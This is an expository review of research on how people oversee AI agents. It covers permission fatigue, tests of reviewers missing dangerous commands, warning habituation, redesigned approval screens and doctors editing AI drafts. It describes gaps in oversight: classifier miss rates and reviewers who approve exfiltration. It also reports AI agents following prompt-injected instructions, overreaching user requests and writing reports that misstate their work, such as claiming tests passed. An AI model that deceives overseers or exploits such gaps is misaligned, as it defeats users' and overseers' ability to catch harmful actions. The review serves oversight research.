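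Fewer approvals don't always mean less oversight. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they step in when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. Interrupting the agent can stop a job that is going wrong, but it can't undo a command that has already sent a password to a stranger.

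### One dangerous command in a coding session

To measure directly how often people miss dangerous commands, researchers have to plant one and see who stops it. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but they didn't know what the study measured.

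Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated check, called auto mode.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
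| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and missed the other 86.4%, while the automated check blocked 89%. The testers also added little protection beyond the check, refusing only about 5% of the 116 commands it allowed. (Anthropic reports the totals, the 800 and the 6, and the other two cells follow from those.)

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the software chose when to make the swap. If it happened at a set time, for example, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the drop might partly reflect differences between fast and slow testers.

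With more than 1,000 testers, a miss rate this high can't be due to chance, but it is less certain what it means for ordinary users. The testers had no projects to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do damage. They may also have thought their job was to finish the coding task. But people who know they are being evaluated might try harder than usual.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The study doesn't give the wording of the commands. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

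The study's most important gap is that Anthropic reports no false refusal rate for either the testers or the check, so nobody can calculate d′. In March, Anthropic published false refusal and miss rates for an earlier version of the check, measured on other data. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees and missed 17% of dangerous actions, though only 52 were tested.

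In the earlier version, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and on its own would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. A slower second pass reconsiders everything the first one flagged, which cuts the false blocks to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%.

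Anthropic can accept some false blocks because they rarely interrupt anyone. Claude usually finds another way to do the job, and the user starts getting prompts again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In March, the company also warned that auto mode could be worse than manual review for someone who checks every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, since it measured typical testers, but it suggests that there are fewer careful reviewers than one might hope.

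Evidence from real work shows a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a language model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

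### Habituation to warnings

Security researchers studied this kind of inattention long before coding agents existed, and found that people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites, and up to about a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about encryption problems. These warnings often appeared on harmless sites.

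Attention to repeated warnings can fade very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people who were shown security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. "Polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance from one showing to the next, held people's attention considerably better, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

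People may need less effort to recognise something familiar, so less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore also measured behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In a three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. In a second experiment, which used brain scans and eye tracking over five days, attention partly recovered overnight.

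A different approach makes people deal with the important text before they can continue. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues had participants answer the same dialog box repeatedly. One field contained unimportant text until, after many repetitions, it changed to critical information. Participants were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when the design briefly delayed them and directed them to that field, for instance by making them retype its contents.

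This resembles the situation of Anthropic's testers, who saw a familiar box in which one line had become dangerous. But the remedy takes time. If retyping a command takes ten seconds, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend nearly 17 minutes retyping, and many would switch the prompts off. A designer could reserve the delay for commands that look risky, but would then need a way to identify them. Other experiments change what the prompt shows about the agent's action.

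Showing fewer prompts avoids much of this problem. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent work freely inside the project's folder but blocks it from the network by default. This reduced prompts by 84%. If one prompt in 1,000 was dangerous before and the sandbox removed only safe ones, one in 160 of the remaining prompts would be dangerous. Each prompt would then deserve more attention, and users would have fewer to review.

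### A game in which players expected danger

People do much better when they know what to look for. In 2026 scalex.dev published a browser game in which the player supervises a coding agent for one minute and approves or refuses its commands. The instructions in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* told players to separate dangerous commands from harmless ones under time pressure.

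After about 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player had missed a third of the threats, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat:

| Kind of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as wiping a disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
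| Reading files outside the project, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players often approved commands that would send data out, even when the relevant information was on the screen. The command they missed most often, approving it 64.7% of the time, ran a script with an ordinary name. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Across three commands of this type, the miss rate was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out.

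The players also refused many harmless commands. Scalex.dev highlights three that players refused 59%, 45% and 43% of the time. It chose these because players often got them wrong, so the average false refusal rate may be lower. Still, frequent refusal helps explain some of the good scores. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

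The game is not a controlled study. Players chose to take part, and a few submitted invented scores. The miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. scalex.dev suggests that the later rise could reflect fatigue or players rushing to beat the clock.

Players refused about two thirds of the threats, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. This must be partly because the players had been warned and were scored on catching threats, while the testers thought they were there to write code. Threats were also far more common in the game, where about 34% of commands were dangerous. Each tester saw one in a whole session.

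### Why people miss rare dangers

People miss a larger share of things that are rare, even when finding them is their job. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this on breast cancer screening at a large hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 X-rays with known cancers and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

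The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in ordinary work and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists there knew they were in a study. But it would be odd if knowing that alone made them more careful than they were with cases they believed were real patients.

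A large body of research suggests that when targets are rare, people mostly become less ready to report them, with little change in how well they can tell targets from non-targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much stronger evidence before reporting a rare target (a standardised difference of 1.80). The change in d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was small and not significant. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts in the evidence people demanded, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80 figure.

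A developer who has approved hundreds of safe commands may therefore refuse a command only if it looks blatantly dangerous. The same developer could still be able to recognise a dangerous command in a quiz.

Rarity probably explains only part of the gap between the game and Anthropic's study. In the radiology experiment, moving from the laboratory to the clinic lowered the catch rate from 88% to 70%, or about 0.65 standard deviations on the scale used for d′. The same shift would lower the players' catch rate from 66% to about 41%, and their rate for the most obviously destructive commands from 88% to about 70%. Both are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. This estimate is crude, since reading an X-ray is very different from reading a line of text, but it suggests that habituation and not knowing there was anything to find could also explain much of the gap.

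Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift is larger when people learn after every answer whether they were right. Developers rarely get explicit feedback like this. But each time they approve a command and see no immediate problem, they may take it as confirmation that approving was right, even if the command quietly copied a password.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students had a slightly higher miss rate, because the typical student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it.

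The effect would be much stronger at the testers' catch rate. If three reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, a majority vote would catch only about 5%. If any one of the three could stop a command, they would catch about 36%, but false refusals would also multiply.

Epping and colleagues then tested whether the form of the answer matters, with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Some answered yes or no to whether an image showed a cancerous cell, and others gave a probability with a slider. One image in five showed a cancerous cell. When the practice images, which had known answers, had the same share of cancers, individual miss rates were similar in both groups, at roughly 35% to 40%.

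The slider helped once the researchers combined nine people's answers. Averaging their probabilities gave a much lower miss rate than the 28% from counting yes and no votes, because people could record doubts that a "no" would have hidden. With a statistical correction based on the images with known answers, the miss rate fell to about 9% and the false alarm rate was about 3%. A developer working alone has no other answers to average, so a slider on a permission prompt would help little unless the software acted on moderate doubt, for example by passing the command to a colleague.

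### Planting test cases

Making dangers seem more common can reduce misses. In the same experiment, people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images with known answers showed them, though they also raised more false alarms. Airport security uses a related method. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of some passengers' bags and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was a test.

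Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied a simple version with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in one block halfway through or scattered among the others, the students found more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts at a remedy. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Making people wait before answering did not help.

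A coding agent could similarly show an occasional fake command that never runs. This would measure how often each reviewer misses a dangerous command, which can't be worked out from the approval log, and it might keep reviewers alert. But the fakes would have to resemble the real dangers. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the test trials. A developer whose fake commands all involved deleting files might get no better at spotting one that steals a password.

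The frequency of test trials is another problem. Becker and colleagues used one for every five real trials, which would add 20 fake commands to a day with 100 prompts. Developers who already find the prompts tiresome would probably not tolerate that, and the experiments don't show how few fake commands would be enough.

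## Redesigned approval requests: more evidence, standing rules and better timing

Test cases can keep reviewers alert, but they don't help when a prompt leaves out a fact the reviewer needs. A designer can keep the approve-or-refuse answer and change what the reviewer sees, which actions reach the reviewer, or when the reviewer is asked. Three recent experiments each tested one of these changes.

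### A permitted email with a forbidden attachment

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like the auditor's report. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

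The researchers compared four screens for requests like this:

- A short description of the action.
- The exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order.
- The same facts as in the log version, organised by consequence.

The consequence screen quotes the user's instruction at the top and shows the file's history next to the pending email. A short statement just above the buttons connects the history to the email: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, because reviewers might then do better just by following the label.

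Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Miss rate | False refusal rate | Median time | Comprehension questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
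| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

As the screens improved, reviewers refused more harmful and harmless requests, but they also got better at telling the two apart. A rough calculation from the table puts d′, a measure of that ability, at about 1.3 for the short description, 1.6 for the full log and 1.8 for the consequence screen. This supports the complaint in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that prompts show too little about what a command will do.

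### Why the last step is uncertain

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Replacing the short description with the full log lowered the miss rate by 22.5 percentage points, and organising the same facts by consequence lowered it by another 8.3. The second drop reflects only ten decisions, since reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen.

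Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, and estimated that the consequence screen lowered the miss rate by 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the screen may help a great deal or not at all.

The interval is wide mainly because the sample is small. Each reviewer judged six harmful requests, so one person who approved everything would account for more than half of the ten-decision gap. Even if every decision had come from a different person, a simple calculation would put the interval at about −20 to 3 points. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and didn't register it in advance. They could have chosen among several reasonable analyses after seeing the data, and the interval doesn't account for that.

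The effect on harmless requests is uncertain too. Reviewers approved 103 of 120 with the consequence screen and 105 with the log, but the adjusted interval runs from an approval rate 10.9 percentage points lower with the screen to one 7.5 points higher. The evidence that the screen saves time is somewhat better. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the screen than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds).

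The consequence screen didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They missed 7 of 30 with either screen. The researchers suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these cases and that a diagram of the steps might work better.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent guessed a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three participants noticed.

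In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

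The third study tested a new interface based on the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the consequence screen than with the log. This may be because their reviewers had a stated restriction to check each action against, while the web tasks often depended on unstated assumptions.

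### Where the evidence comes from

A designer could have the agent write the consequence statement, but agents' reports leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports have to be selective, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But some reports claimed things the log didn't support. One said all tests had passed in a session where the agent hadn't run any. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done.

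Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts from a separate program that records each action and its effects. When the agent writes a file, this program records everything the agent used to make it. A monitor then compares the pending action with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown".

In the experiment with reviewers, every consequence statement was correct. In a separate test, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. Reviewers get no warning about a violation the monitor misses, and a confident but wrong statement could mislead them more than a raw log would. The researchers propose testing this by showing people deliberately wrong statements.

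The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, blocking everything marked "violation" or "unknown" cut runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. But when part of the record was missing, the same policy cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

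### Rules set in advance

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) covers 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It finds that the commercial agents tend to offer an automated AI check as the only alternative to constant requests. Users can't always control that check. Standing rules could give them more control by letting them decide about a whole class of actions at once, for example by telling an agent never to post in public.

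*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, mostly about a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request (overreach), such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

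One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that a language model escalated, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

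| | Approved every action | Approved what the model escalated | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The rule-setting group blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 points below that of people who approved every action (interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below that of the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

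The rules left most decisions to the user. The 35 people set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The seven cases of overreach came up 245 times in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the user under "ask" rules, and people approved 133 (66.8%).

Users of coding agents often write rules to avoid prompts, but most of these participants kept the prompts and then approved the requests. Choosing "ask" protects users only if they later refuse the right requests, though it may feel like the cautious middle option.

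### Why the rule-setters approved more overreach

The approval rates of 66.8% among the rule-setters and 40.3% among people asked to approve each action cover different sets of decisions, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the rule-setters judged worse. Everyone in the other groups decided on all seven cases of overreach. The rule-setters saw a case only if they had chosen "ask" for that category, and the people most opposed to an action could have ruled it out beforehand with "never".

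For example, 23 rule-setters were asked whether the assistant could read their bank transactions, and 15 approved (65.2%). Another ten had already chosen "never" for private information, and two had chosen "allow". Counting all 35 people, the assistant read the transactions in 17 cases (48.6%). The rate was 35.3% among people who were asked to approve every action, so more than half of the apparent gap for this action came from leaving out the 12 people who had already set a rule.

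This selection can't explain the overall result. Across all 245 cases in the rule-setting group, 148 (60.4%) went ahead, still 20 percentage points above the rate for people asked to approve each action.

Software first assigned participants to the three groups at random. Yan then recruited more people for the rule-setting group alone, because it had fewer completed sessions than the others. These later participants might have differed from the earlier ones. But in the original random sample, the rule-setters blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action (interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits didn't create the effect.

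The original sample was split into groups of 34, 44 and 16 people, and equal random assignment would rarely leave a group as small as 16. People may have dropped out more often when they had to set rules first, or the software may not have given each group equal odds. If certain kinds of people dropped out of the rule-setting group, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

Seeing fewer prompts probably wasn't the cause, because the group with the model saw about as many as the rule-setters did and approved 46.1% of the overreach. The rule-setters don't seem to have rushed either. They spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 for people who approved every action, though those people also had to click through very easy cases.

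People who had set a rule may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, and so seen an "ask" prompt as a sign that the system was working. This is speculation, and the groups didn't differ reliably in how much control they reported. Yan cautions that the experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't show which part of the rule-setting process made the difference. Some people also went against views they had given before the task, when they were asked how they felt about actions like these. In 56 cases, a rule-setter had answered "never" about an action and later received a prompt for it under an "ask" rule. Rule-setters approved the action in 24 of those cases.

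All 31 rule-setters who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, as did 88.2% of those who approved every action. The call counted as overreach because the user hadn't requested it, but many people would welcome it. This definition may make all three groups look more careless than they were, though it doesn't explain the difference between them, since they faced the same actions.

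The four categories may have been too broad for people to commit to a rule. A "never delete anything" rule would protect an old work timesheet from deletion but also stop the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary. In total, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Every attempt to access private information in the simulated day was overreach, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category, though they couldn't have known when they set the rule that every attempt would be overreach.

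Yan suggests that an assistant could learn narrower rules from a user's answers. For example, if the user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the assistant could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about others. Before the user picks "ask", it could also show which actions would trigger prompts.

Rules would probably let more unwanted actions through in real use, because the experiment assigned each action to a category by hand and a working system needs software to do it. Yan built a classifier for this with a language model. In a simulation, "never" rules based on its labels failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

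### When to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. Most of the agents they reviewed finish the whole task before showing the result. They also watched eight people handle agents' mistakes. The participants typically checked the result first. If it looked wrong, they went through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

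Each check takes time, but checking too rarely means more steps to inspect and redo after an error. The researchers wrote a program that finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes a fixed time per step, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [D × (m − i) + F + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

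C is the time to check the result, D the time to inspect one step, F the time to explain the fix and R the time to redo one step. V(x) is the lowest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has verified step x. V is zero at the end of the task, so the program works backwards from there and picks the best next check for each starting point.

For example, suppose an agent gets each step of a 12-step task right 91% of the time, so only 32% of runs are free of errors. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10. With a single check at the end, finding and fixing the first error takes about 62 seconds on average across all runs, including those without errors. With checks after steps 4, 8 and 12, finding and fixing the first error in each stretch takes about 31 seconds in total. The two extra checks take 20 seconds, so they save about 11 seconds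 overall. This ignores any new mistakes the agent makes while redoing steps.

More accurate agents need fewer checks. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the program schedules a check after nearly every step when the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it schedules only one check, at the end.

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. For each kind of task, everyone tried both scheduled checks and a single check at the end. Each person supervised seven runs, six of which had an error planted early, midway or late.

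Scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.5%. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

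The many errors in the experiment gave frequent checks an advantage. In a run without errors, extra checks only add time. The researchers based their success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step on the agents of the time, and agents have become much more reliable since. Participants also spent most of the measured time waiting for the agent. A person who does something else during a long run may care more about avoiding interruptions than about finishing 36 seconds sooner.

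The placement of the checks seems to matter less than their number. In a simulation, the best policy that checked at random steps used about as many checks as the researchers' schedule and was only slightly slower. An agent's developer could probably get most of the benefit with a few evenly spaced checks.

The program's main limitation for oversight is its assumption that people notice every error when they check. In the study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The program also counts only time. A mid-task check can save an accountant from redoing a badly formatted report, but redoing a payroll sheet won't bring back a copy that has already gone to the auditor. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include factors besides time and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

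### What each change costs

The table compares the drawbacks of these changes. The figures come from different tasks and people, so they show the direction of each trade-off better than its size.

| Change | Miss rate | False refusal rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact details instead of a short description | 11.7 points lower | 1.7 points higher | 7.1 s more per decision |
| Full log instead of exact details | 10.8 points lower | 2.5 points higher | 15.2 s more per decision |
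| Consequence screen instead of full log | 8.3 points lower (uncertain) | 1.7 points higher (uncertain) | 5.4 s less per decision |
| Prompts chosen by a model instead of approving every action | 5.8 points higher | 2.8 points lower | 22 s less per simulated day |
| Setting rules first instead of approving every action | 20.1 points higher | 3.8 points lower in the original random sample | 13 s less per simulated day (uncertain) |
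| Checks during a task instead of only at the end | Not reported | Not reported | 36 s less per task |

Reviewers given better evidence missed fewer harmful requests, but they took longer and refused more harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, a reviewer with the short description would let 11 harmful requests through and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, the reviewer would let about 5 through and refuse about 139, and would spend nearly five more hours. For each additional harmful request stopped, the reviewer would refuse about nine more harmless ones and spend about 45 more minutes. With harmful requests this rare, real reviewers would probably miss more of them and refuse fewer harmless ones than this estimate assumes.

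Standing rules had the opposite effect in Yan's experiment. People got fewer prompts and blocked slightly less useful work, but let through much more overreach. Setting the rules took about 31 seconds per person. If people kept the same rules for a second day, they might save about 45 seconds compared with approving every action, but that is a small benefit compared with the harm of an assistant reading their private messages.

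People can also keep the miss rate down by stopping a task whenever something looks odd, but then the task doesn't get done. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something they didn't expect.

A refusal would be less of a setback if the reviewer could also say what to do instead. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, but they could only accept or reject its proposal.

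## Approval with edits: doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients

Some of the best evidence on approval with edits comes from doctors, because many hospitals now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages.

Patients send these messages through a portal, a website or app that connects to their medical record. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how the drafts work at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands:

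1. A patient's message arrives, and software sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork.
2. GPT-4 receives the message, instructions for that category and parts of the patient's record, such as allergies and future appointments. It then drafts a reply.
3. The doctor sees the message and the draft, and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank reply.
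4. The doctor writes or edits the reply and sends it.

The doctor can't send the draft from the first screen. This adds a step to review it, but the software can't ensure that the doctor reads it.

### Errors that doctors left in

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in drafts like these. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies in a simulation. Four of the drafts had a significant error:

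- A typo in the name of a medicine.
- Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- General advice about stomach viruses for a child who had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and between seven and nine (35% to 45%) sent the faulty reply unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors.

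Some doctors must have edited a faulty draft without fixing its error. If at least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, at least four missed the error but changed something else. Only five doctors flagged the problem with the child's reply, so at least six edited that draft and missed it. A log would record those replies as reviewed and corrected.

Afterwards, 19 of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. A hospital relying on a satisfaction survey would have had little reason to worry.

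The experiment was small. Every doctor worked from drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The patients were fictitious, which may have made the doctors less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if serious errors are rarer in ordinary work, doctors may miss a larger share of them, as radiologists did with rare cancers. The researchers suspect that a run of good drafts made the doctors less vigilant.

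### How far a draft pulls the reply

A draft can also change what a doctor writes even when it contains no obvious error. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six radiation oncologists answer questions from made-up cancer patients. The doctors first wrote replies themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send. They did not know who or what had written the drafts.

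| | Written by hand | GPT-4's draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between doctors on content (average kappa) | 0.10 | not applicable | 0.52 |

The researchers also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. In content, the edited replies didn't differ significantly from the drafts, but they differed a great deal from the replies the doctors had written themselves. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts offered more education, more self-care advice and more plans for what to do if things got worse. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. The similarity between the drafts and the edited replies suggests that doctors often didn't add those steps when a draft left them out.

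The weight of advice formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the drafts influenced the doctors' replies. For length, it gives (160 − 34) / (169 − 34), or about 0.93, compared with 0.51 for the pathologists who saw a suggested percentage of tumour cells. This estimate uses averages over all the replies, and length is not a clinical judgement. The doctors were also told to make the draft acceptable, not to turn it into what they would have written, so a doctor who left in a useful paragraph was doing the task properly.

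The higher agreement between doctors is not clear evidence of improvement, because two doctors who edit the same draft start with the same content and agree perfectly if neither changes it. Chen and colleagues see consistency as a possible benefit, but they also warn that doctors may be adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to communicate their own.

This can be harmful because the assessments are sometimes wrong. In 11 of 156 survey answers (7.1%), the doctors judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one that it could lead to death. Most of these drafts got the urgency wrong. But Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that the doctors considered 58.3% of the drafts acceptable to send without editing.

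There is some evidence that doctors resist a draft's content. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In examples of real use from one of these studies, doctors kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. We can't tell from examples how common this is, but doctors may well edit more thoroughly with real patients than in a simulation.

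### Why a faulty draft is easy to send

A doctor writing a reply from scratch first has to decide what the patient needs. With an AI draft, the doctor can skip that decision and just check whether the text sounds reasonable. For example, advice about fluids and rest sounds reasonable for a vomiting child unless the doctor has already considered that the vomiting could be a sign of diabetes.

Omissions, such as a missing warning, are particularly hard to catch when reviewing a draft. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that finding one means recognising what is absent instead of correcting what is present. However, most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment also missed the typo and the outdated vaccination advice in the drafts, so omissions explain only part of the problem.

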